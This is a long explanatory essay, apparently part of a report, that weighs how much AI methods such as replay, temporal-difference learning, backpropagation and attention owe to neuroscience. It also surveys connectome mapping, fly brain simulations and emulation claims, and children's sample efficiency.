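Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Early programs of this kind adjusted their weights after each move and then discarded the experience. Lin (1992) called this wasteful in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are harmful to repeat.

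Lin's simulated creature had to find food and avoid enemies. The program stored each experience as a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. It then trained repeatedly on its recent experiences, which helped it learn faster. Lin replayed each sequence backwards, so that the effect of a reward could spread to all the earlier moves in one pass.

The hippocampus appears to do something very similar. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from many hippocampal cells at once in three rats for *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep* (1994). Cells that had fired together when a rat was in a particular place tended to fire together again when it slept afterwards. This paper appeared two years after Lin's, but Lin could have known of some earlier evidence, because Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson had reported in 1989 that single cells active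 during waking are also more active in later sleep. However, his paper cites no studies of replay in the brain, and his reasons for using replay all concern efficiency, so experience replay fails the second condition as an invention.

Replay is better described as a revived idea. In 2015 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the program beat earlier learning programs on 43 of them, and that switching replay off caused "a severe deterioration in performance". Successive screens are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order sees long runs of similar examples, which replay prevents by mixing them up.

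Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) write in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that theories of memory "directly inspired" this use of replay. In the best-known theory, the hippocampus stores an event after a single exposure and replays it during rest, so that the slower-learning neocortex can absorb it without losing earlier memories. Lin had already supplied the method, and the theory gave DeepMind a reason to expect it to be important. But the theory itself came partly from computing, because its originators proposed it to deal with a known fault of artificial networks, which tend to overwrite an old skill when they learn a new one.

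The same fault led to a clearer case of borrowing. Microscope studies found that when an animal learns a task, some of its dendritic spines grow and then keep their size while it learns other tasks. Erasing these changes makes the animal forget the task. DeepMind researchers wrote an algorithm that similarly slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, and networks trained with it forgot less. The algorithm meets all three conditions, but it has had little influence on today's large models, whose developers usually protect old skills by mixing old training material with new.

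### From Pavlov's dogs to dopamine

A program that wins a game after 40 moves has to work out which moves deserve the credit. Temporal-difference learning does this without waiting for the result. After every step, the program compares its new prediction of future reward with its previous one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the program predicts from situation *s* onwards. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The program then takes a step, receives a reward *r* and reaches situation *s*′, where its prediction is V(s′). The reward prediction error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). The program raises V(s) when δ is positive, meaning things turned out better than predicted, and lowers it when δ is negative.

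Suppose a light always comes before a tone, and the tone before food worth 10 points. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every predicted value starts at zero, and each error moves the prediction halfway towards its target. In the first round the food is unexpected, so δ is 10 and the value of the tone rises to 5. In the second round, when the tone follows the light, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the value of the light rises to 2.25. After many rounds the value of the tone is 10, the value of the light is 9, and the food causes no error. If the food then fails to appear, δ is −10.

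Psychologists had long known that animals behave this way. Once a dog has learned that a tone means food, it can learn to respond to a light that comes before the tone, even if food never directly follows the light. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to how much a reward surprises them, which is the reward minus the predicted reward, or *r* − V. Their formula has no term for the next prediction, so it can't explain how the light gets its value from the tone. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto addressed such problems in a 1981 paper on conditioning, and Sutton published the general theory of temporal-difference learning in 1988.

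Hassabis and colleagues consider temporal-difference learning "inextricably intertwined" with research on animals. Gershman sees a much weaker connection. Sutton and Barto wrote about conditioning in 1981 and 1990, drawing on largely the same experimental results, but only the 1990 work contains the method. Gershman argues that if the results had been a powerful inspiration, Sutton and Barto should have found the method in 1981. But an experiment can inspire a method even if the mathematics takes years to work out, and the experiment with the light and the tone defined the problem quite precisely.

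Evidence from neurons came later still, in the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. At first the neurons fired when the monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a signal meant juice, they fired at the signal instead, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice didn't arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this pattern as a reward prediction error. In the example above, the surprise likewise moves from the food to the light, and a missing meal produces a negative error.

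The idea therefore went from animal psychology to computing and then to brain research. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, write that both animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. For temporal-difference learning, the dates mainly support the influence of behaviour. Brain research has continued to draw on ideas from computing. In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved their game-playing programs by having them predict a range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020 DeepMind researchers and Harvard neuroscientists reported signs that dopamine cells in mice do the same.

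Some current AI uses only half of the formula. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a method for training models to reason. The model answers a question several times, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are right and earn one point each, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get an error of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. This resembles Rescorla and Wagner's *r* − V, though the designers had statistical reasons for using it. It involves no prediction from one step to the next. Temporal-difference learning is most useful where rewards come late and intermediate situations are easy to evaluate, as in backgammon and Go.

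### Backpropagation and the transformer

Nearly all of today's leading models depend on two inventions with weaker connections to the brain. One of them, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, giving an output of 6. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and raising the second by the same amount raises it by 0.02. Backpropagation finds all such rates in one pass from the output back to the input, even when there are billions of weights.

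Paul Werbos described backpropagation in 1974, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made it famous in 1986. Werbos later said that he had been trying to put Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematics. That theory was not a finding about neurons, and Quanta Magazine notes that the idea for backpropagation didn't come directly from neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues say that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what the method meant for intelligence, but this doesn't show that the idea came from brains. In its usual form, backpropagation also requires error signals to travel backwards through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, and nobody has found a brain that does this.

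Most language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention. To interpret "it" in a sentence, the network gives every available word a score, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent those words. The noun that "it" refers to might get a weight of 0.8, and the other words would share the remaining 0.2.

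Two of the inventors of an earlier version of attention, made for translation in 2014, have given different accounts of its origin. According to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, Yoshua Bengio was impressed by the brain's ability to concentrate on one thing and block out the rest. His student Dzmitry Bahdanau recalled, in an email that became public in 2024, that he was thinking of English exercises at school, in which he looked back and forth between the text and his translation. He said Bengio suggested the word "attention" when the paper was nearly finished. Both accounts may be accurate, but neither refers to a specific discovery about the brain. Zador and colleagues claim only that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" the method.

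Bengio and his co-workers also had to weaken the feature that impressed him. Backpropagation can't trace an error through an abrupt choice, such as ignoring some words completely, so they let every word keep some weight. This change made the idea practical but departed from biology, as the shared filters did in convolution. The transformer departs further, since it takes in all the words of a passage at once, whereas a reader takes them in order. Its designers chose this because computer chips can do many calculations quickly in parallel.

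### How large is the debt?

Hassabis and colleagues argue that workable designs for intelligence are probably so rare that it makes sense to study the one already known, the brain. In their view, a discovery about the brain can suggest a new algorithm or support an existing one. If an algorithm performs poorly but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to keep working on it. Hassabis and colleagues are looking for the brain's methods, so they don't ask engineers to copy its cells.

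Some of the examples that Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick give are less secure than they suggest. They trace dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, to the random firing of neurons. But when the inventors of dropout explained their motivation in 2014, they referred to an idea from nature that wasn't about brains, a theory about sex in evolution in which genes have to work well with many different partners. Hassabis and his colleagues also mention new statistical methods and faster computers among the causes of recent progress in *AI and Neuroscience* (2017), a blog post about their review, and present neuroscience as a contribution that people overlook.

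Zador and colleagues go further, calling neuroscience "an essential driver" of AI. LeCun and Bengio are among the 27 coauthors, and their account of what inspired them deserves some weight, although the paper is also an appeal for research funding. The paper proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver would have to build a dam as convincingly as a real one. The reasoning is that animals spent hundreds of millions of years evolving skilled movement and perception, while abstract thought is recent and should be comparatively easy once the rest is in place. AI has since developed in the opposite order, reaching the top level in mathematics before any robot could match a beaver's movement and perception.

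They concede that the neuroscience findings that still guide AI are often decades old, and that the two fields exchange ideas much less than they used to. They regard this as a missed opportunity. But AI advanced fastest when this exchange was rarest, which is hard to explain if neuroscience was essential throughout.

Gershman doubts that researchers can find principles just by observing the brain. A recording from a thousand neurons doesn't show which features matter, so they need a theory first. In his examples, the theory came from outside biology. Information theory, from engineering, led to ideas about how neurons encode signals efficiently, and physicists' work on large groups of particles led to models of memory. He thinks ideas have moved mostly from engineering to neuroscience. When Harvard set up an institute for brain-inspired AI, he suggested limiting its computers to the power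 of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the directors declined.

His argument shows that data alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that they contributed nothing. Fukushima needed mathematics to build his network, but he also needed to know that the cortex has cells that pool the signals of other cells. Broad ideas pass the test best: simple units with thresholds, learning by changing connections, and layers of local detectors. All were available by about 1965. They became useful technology mostly through engineering, which sometimes ignored the biology.

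### Recent attempts to borrow more

Researchers have made many proposals for borrowing more from brains. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends giving large models the ability to act, a hierarchical structure and a memory for particular events, but doesn't test whether these changes would improve them. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* reviews a workshop that the US National Institutes of Health held in November 2024, with talks on subjects from insects to astrocytes, the star-shaped cells that support neurons.

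Some of the better evidence comes from a network that one speaker, Panayiota Poirazi, published with Spyridon Chavlis in early 2025. Its units have branches, like the dendrites of real neurons, and each branch receives only part of the input. The network matched or beat ordinary networks on several image-classification tasks with far fewer parameters. Quanta Magazine reports a similar result from Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University, which found in 2024 that networks learn better when their artificial neurons fire at different rates. These gains came from small networks, and such gains often shrink or disappear in large ones. Ramaswamy also warns that a network with too much biological detail takes a lot of computing power to run.

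The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025, proved to be an instructive failure, though it seemed a success at first. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, an arrangement based on the brain, where different regions work at different speeds. The early results looked good because, with only 27 million parameters, the model scored 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids on which much larger language models had struggled.

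The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then examined which parts of the model contributed to its performance. The model scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, still remarkable for its size. When the foundation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score stayed within about five percentage points. Most of the benefit came from a procedure that let the model revise its answer repeatedly. That October Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, discarded the biological argument, kept the revision procedure and used a single network of 7 million parameters, which scored about 45 per cent. Sapient's designers had used a real feature of brains and their system worked, so it was only by checking the third condition that researchers could see that the feature wasn't the reason for its success.

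### Brain-like features that nobody copied

Trained networks sometimes develop features of the brain without being told to. The 2012 image classifier AlexNet began with 96 filters set to random numbers. After training on 1.2 million photographs, many of the filters detected edges at particular angles, much like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats.

The photographs probably explain the likeness. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, except where one object ends and another begins, so edges are an efficient way to describe almost any scene. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed this in 1996 with a program that also developed edge detectors. Its task was to reconstruct small pieces of natural images using as few active units as possible, without having to recognise anything. The likeness is also shallower than it appears. Gershman cites a 2021 study in which trained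 networks predicted the activity of early visual areas only slightly better than untrained ones.

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus. Each one fires when an animal reaches any of a set of points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London trained a network to keep track of its position in a simulated room, given only its speed and direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. A simulated animal that used this network found its way to goals and took shortcuts. The result seemed to show that grids are the natural way for both brains and machines to keep track of position.

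Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in 2022 by training thousands of networks with slightly different designs. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grids. Whether grids formed depended mainly on the output the networks were trained to produce. In these experiments the output imitates place cells, neurons that each fire in one part of a room, and the researchers choose the shape of each cell's response. Grids appeared reliably when the researchers gave each place cell a central peak surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity, a shape that real place cells aren't known to have. Grids rarely formed when the response was a plain peak or when the output was ordinary map coordinates. The spacing of the grid also depended on a width that the researchers had set.

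Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had trained grid-forming networks themselves, replied that their theory had already predicted which choices would produce grids and which wouldn't. This answers the charge that the result was an accident, but a network can still track its position well without grids, so the task alone doesn't explain them. The designers had unintentionally built in part of the result by choosing among outputs until the network looked like a brain.

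Similar caution applies to comparisons between language models and brains. Researchers record people's brain activity as they read or listen to sentences, and give the same sentences to a language model. They then fit a formula that predicts the recorded activity from the model's internal numbers, and test it on sentences not used to fit it. According to Quanta Magazine, Evelina Fedorenko's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has found that these formulas often work well, and that different models resemble both the brain and one another.

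Some of this success came from how researchers chose the test data. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike, so test moments picked at random have close neighbours among the moments used to fit the formula. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that, on some widely used recordings, a trivial model based only on which moments were close together predicted brain activity better than a language model did. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used stricter tests in 2025 and still found a resemblance between language models and the brain. It grew mainly while the models were learning the rules of language, and was less closely related to their later gains in knowledge and reasoning. Once models predicted words better than people do, further improvement no longer made them reliably more brain-like.

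These results are useful to neuroscientists as well as engineers. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) recommends that neuroscientists look in the brain for principles that have worked in AI, such as attention and the laws that relate a network's size to its performance.

Convergence suggests that a solution is good, but also that designers didn't need to copy it from the brain. If a network learns edge detectors by itself, they are probably a good way to process images, but an engineer who had never heard of Hubel and Wiesel would have got them anyway. Copying them would have saved some training at most. Copying the brain is most useful when ordinary training keeps missing a solution that the brain has found, and in those cases there is no convergence.

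Convergence can still help an engineer choose between methods that perform about equally well. Gershman recommends using it this way, arguing that if engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, it is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Dopamine recordings provided this kind of support for temporal-difference learning. But the evidence is weaker when the two discoveries are less independent. The edge detectors in AlexNet and in cats are nearly independent, since neither was copied from the other, though both learned from a world full of edges. Language models are less independent of human brains because they train on sentences people produced, so they may have inherited some of their similarity to brains, as birds and mammals may have inherited some of the similarity between theirs.

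## Can the design be read from a brain's wiring?

Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell at a time, so they could easily miss any principle that depends on how thousands of cells connect. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. If a brain's design lies in its wiring, a complete connectome should contain that design, and engineers could study the map or copy it in software.

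### Slicing, tracing and checking

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, because technicians have to fix the tissue with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, about a two-thousandth of the width of a hair. An electron microscope photographs every slice. Software then lines up the pictures and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. People check the result, because one false join merges two neurons in the map.

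Most of the labour in mapping a brain's wiring is proofreading, or checking the traced neurons for errors. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the fruit fly. In 2018, when a team first photographed a whole adult fly brain, reconstructing one neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete map of that brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. AI had become much better at tracing by then, so proofreading took only roughly half an hour per neuron, or 33 person-years in total.

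The finished map is essentially a table of how many synapses each neuron makes onto each other neuron. It doesn't give the exact strength or delay of a synapse, or the electrical properties of the cells (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Electron microscopes also reveal little about which chemicals a neuron releases or responds to, and mapmakers often miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map doesn't show signals carried by neuropeptides, small proteins that can pass between neurons with no synapse between them.

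A wiring map of a dead brain lacks the learning rules, its most serious omission for an AI designer. It shows the connections that resulted from growth and experience, but not how experience changed them. If the genome mostly holds rules for growing and learning, the map records only what those rules produced in one animal.

### A worm with 302 neurons

John White and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986. It mapped the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, along with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. The project took 15 years. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the job, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens.

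The map combines data from five worms. Biologists have since mapped about ten individuals, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, although mostly the same pairs of neurons touch each other. Much of the detail in any one map may therefore be unimportant, but nobody knows which details those are.

Forty years after the first map, nobody has fully simulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls, but in its published version signals passed only from the nerves to the body. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals go both ways, and the virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. But BAAIWorm includes only 136 neurons, and its designers had electrical measurements for just five of them. The designers adjusted the model's synapses until the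 network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

A 2023 experiment shows why the map was not enough. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on individual neurons in living worms and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that couldn't be predicted from the wiring, because neurons also influence one another outside synapses. The worm may be an unusually hard case, because it relies heavily on signals outside synapses and few of its neurons fire the all-or-nothing pulses typical of larger animals.

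### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much the wiring could predict almost by itself. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and gave them all the same electrical properties. A neuron's voltage *v* rests at −52 millivolts, and when it reaches −45 the neuron fires and resets. In between, it follows two equations:

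T × dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest)

τ × dg/dt = −g

Here *g* is the input the neuron is receiving, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. One spike through 100 excitatory synapses raises *g* by 27.5 millivolts, but *g* fades faster than *v* can respond, so *v* rises by only about 4 millivolts. It must rise by 7 for the neuron to fire, which takes two such spikes in quick succession.

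Software had already predicted from the microscope images which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the other constants came from earlier studies. The researchers fitted only the 0.275, choosing it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis for feeding, to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate.

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. All ten responded in the simulation, and it correctly predicted that eight of them could activate MN9. For a broader test, the researchers bred flies in which red light switches on one chosen type of neuron, and tested 106 types. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and ten did. Four of the 95 types predicted to have no effect also made the fly lift its proboscis.

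That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106. But only 14 types had any effect, so answering "no effect" every time would have been right 92 times. It is more impressive that the simulation found ten of those 14 with one false alarm.

The simulation also predicted things that nobody knew. Biologists had linked one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, with attraction to low levels of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved that way. In a separate circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Although these counts are fairly close, the simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed it.

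To check that the wiring mattered, the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar then activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real strengths. Of the 164 predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Leaving out the test of 106 types lowers this to 84 per cent.

The simulation's failures match gaps in the map and the model. Simulated neurons stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. The simulation missed that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, perhaps by inhibiting another cell that normally suppresses feeding. It also missed the role of a type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies fed as poorly as if the cells had been silenced, so these cells probably communicate through neuropeptides,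 which the map doesn't show.

### Wiring plus a task

Identical neurons may be enough for a feeding reflex, but detecting movement requires comparing the present with the recent past, so some cells must respond later than others. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to find the values missing from the wiring diagram.

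The researchers built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1.5 million connections, to model part of the visual system behind a fly's right eye. Wiring maps existed only for small pieces of this system, so they joined the pieces and repeated the pattern across 721 columns. All neurons of one type have the same resting voltage and speed of response, and all connections from one type to another have the same strength per synapse. This left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. They used backpropagation to train the network to judge the direction and speed of movement in clips from a computer-animated film, without giving it any recordings from fly neurons.

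The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of whether a cell type responds more to brightening or to darkening was right for all 32 types where biologists already knew the answer. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as detectors of direction, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones.

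Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted most responses to brightening and darkening, but did poorly on direction. Trained networks also did poorly if the researchers built in only which types of cell connect, without the detailed pattern of connections.

The predictions were wrong for one cell type that feeds into T5. More worryingly, some networks learned the task in the wrong way. In a real fly, T4c cells respond to upward movement. The 50 networks fell into three groups, in which these cells preferred upward movement, downward movement or neither. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the wrong solutions were only 0.4 and 1.1 per cent worse. Researchers without recordings from flies would have little else to help them choose between the groups. However, one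 measurement of T4c is enough to identify the correct group, which also gives the right answer for two other cell types.

Lappalainen and colleagues think their method worked partly because neurons connect to few of their possible partners. They tested this on artificial networks that read handwritten digits. Knowing which units connect, but not how strongly, let them predict the units' activity well when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed (a correlation of 0.85) and badly when 80 per cent did (0.38). Sparse wiring also makes it easier to measure the missing connection strengths directly. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil and colleagues propose stimulating neurons to measure how much each affects the others. Since only about one pair in 10,000 shares a synapse, the wiring map would leave few pairs to measure.

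The method also depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, but they can't name such a precise task for most of the mammalian cortex. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to work out the purpose from the wiring. He predicted that six cell types in the fly's visual system help it recognise shapes and respond to lines at particular angles, and left the tests to experimenters. Hubel and Wiesel had already found cells in cats that respond to angled lines, so Seung had a theory of what to look for.

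### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The cube contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain has, but 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly. The map covers about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, and many fibres extend beyond its edges. By January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

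The map is especially valuable because the researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse, so they can compare what a cell did with what it connects to. But an artificial neural network can predict such activity without wiring data. Eric Wang and colleagues trained one on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to films it had not been trained on.

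### Copying a brain without understanding it

In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished models like Wang's from emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues, who adopt the distinction, explain that a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation of the writer. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

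Whole brain emulation means software that reproduces a particular brain's function by simulating its parts. It requires less understanding than any other way of using nature as a blueprint. Engineers would have to know how neurons work and affect one another, but not why their arrangement produces thought. Similarly, a copyist can reproduce a letter in a language she can't read, as long as she can tell the ink from the stains. But nobody can yet tell which of a brain's physical details an emulation would have to include. Neuropeptides, gap junctions, particular proteins and the glial cells that surround neurons may all be essential, or some may not matter.

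The price of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it would cost another $7–21 billion.

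E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation, is therefore trying to eliminate most proofreading. It gives neurons different combinations of proteins so that software can tell which pieces belong to the same neuron. In a small block of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that the organisation hopes to deliver a whole mouse connectome in five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron.

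Recording a brain's activity may be harder than mapping its wiring. Researchers can take years to image a dead brain, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect every spike. In mice, light scatters too much to reach the deeper regions, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will have to infer what most neurons do from their structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Computing speed is a smaller obstacle. Simulating a simplified mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single chip can provide, but it also takes one or two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip holds.

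*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report, estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a bee's, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could happen within the decade. A human emulation might come too late to matter for AI. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, and would be valuable mainly if a worldwide halt to AI development gave them time to mature. The record so far supports this, since AI systems were proving famous conjectures before anyone had emulated a worm.

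### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* adds that the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure probably comes from the test of 106 cell types, in which always answering "no effect" would have scored 87 per cent.

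The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The fly in the video follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats. Its brain is the simulation by Shiu and colleagues, its visual system is the network by Lappalainen and colleagues, and its body is another published model, with 87 joints. The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds.

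The connection between them is the weak part. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon Systems used a handful, which control turning and speed, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The visual system is "somewhat 'decorative'", because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does. The company also says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, now its head of engineering, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

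*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) showed that a realistic walk proves little. The team connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual network, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly. Shiu's earlier study addressed this kind of objection for feeding by shuffling the connections, but Eon's account describes no such test for the embodied fly.

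More virtual flies followed in September 2026, after researchers published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026) reports that two days later Evan Smith, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra, had a simulated fly moving around in the video game Minecraft, and concludes that whole brain emulation is coming within reach of individuals. Mineault examined similar demonstrations and found that most of those with public code don't run the full loop from senses to movement. The maker of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said the fly had learned a single track and hardly used its vision. In other projects, most of the performance came from a flexible trained network, so "the connectome is beside the point".

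The new map could still help because it includes the nerve cord, which carries the brain's commands to the legs. Researchers could replace some of the hand-chosen controls with the cord's real wiring.

### Has a connectome improved an AI system?

The best candidates for designs read from wiring come from small circuits. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues built a network that kept a car in its lane with only 19 control neurons, in four layers modelled on the worm's wiring. It handled noisy images better than much larger networks did. But an ordinary convolutional network processed the images first, and the 19 neurons were of an unusual type, so we can't attribute the performance to the worm's wiring alone.

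In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha borrowed a method from the fly's sense of smell. About 50 kinds of input fan out to 2,000 cells, and the circuit then silences all but the most active 5 per cent. A computer using the same steps to find similar items in a large collection beat a standard method on several data sets. This design principle does come from wiring, but biologists had worked it out by studying one circuit before anyone had a complete map of the adult fly's brain. Neither idea has had much influence on today's leading models.

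Complete wiring maps have mostly confirmed designs that people already had. Mineault describes the repeating circuits behind a fly's eye as very similar to a convolutional network, which engineers had been using for decades. He also describes a ring of neurons that works as the fly's compass. Theorists had proposed such rings in the 1990s to explain how rats keep track of direction. Connectome research has gained a great deal from AI, which researchers use to trace neurons and which supplied the method for training a model of the fly's visual system. E11 Bio hopes that connectomes will one day help explain creativity and curiosity well enough to recreate them in machines.

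The animals whose brains are easiest to map may also be the least useful as sources of design ideas. A fly's wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and determines much of its behaviour, so its map is close to a design, but mainly for a fly's inborn skills. In the mammalian cortex, learning plays a much larger role, and a map mostly shows what one animal learned. To find the learning rule, researchers would have to compare brains before and after learning. Mapping kills the animal, so they would need at least two animals, and even two worms of the same age can differ in nearly half of their synaptic connections without having learned anything different.

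## What can brains do with less data and energy than machines?

Children learn with little data and little power, although nobody can yet read the brain's learning rules from its wiring. Many people now cite the brain as proof that such efficient learning is possible. The founders of Flapping Airplanes, an AI laboratory in San Francisco that raised $180 million in January 2026, built their company on this idea. According to startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, they reason that some way of learning from far less data must exist, because current systems train on nearly all of accessible history, while a person takes in at most a few billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of text by adulthood.

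The argument remains strong even though machines have caught up with people in mathematics, because no machine has yet learned as much as a person does from as little data. But it only shows that such learning is possible for someone born with a human brain. Evolution may have built much of what this learning requires into the brain before birth, and most of the dispute about the gap between people and machines is over how much.

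### How many words does a child hear?

Sample efficiency is how little experience or data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In one study, 329 young children around Denver wore small recorders in their clothes, and software counted about 12,600 adult words in a typical 12-hour day, including words spoken to other people. At that rate, a child would hear 4.6 million words a year and about 60 million by age 13. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the total at less than 100 million.

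Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on the family. By age 20, a person at the low end has heard about 30 million words, while a keen reader at the high end may have taken in 400 million.

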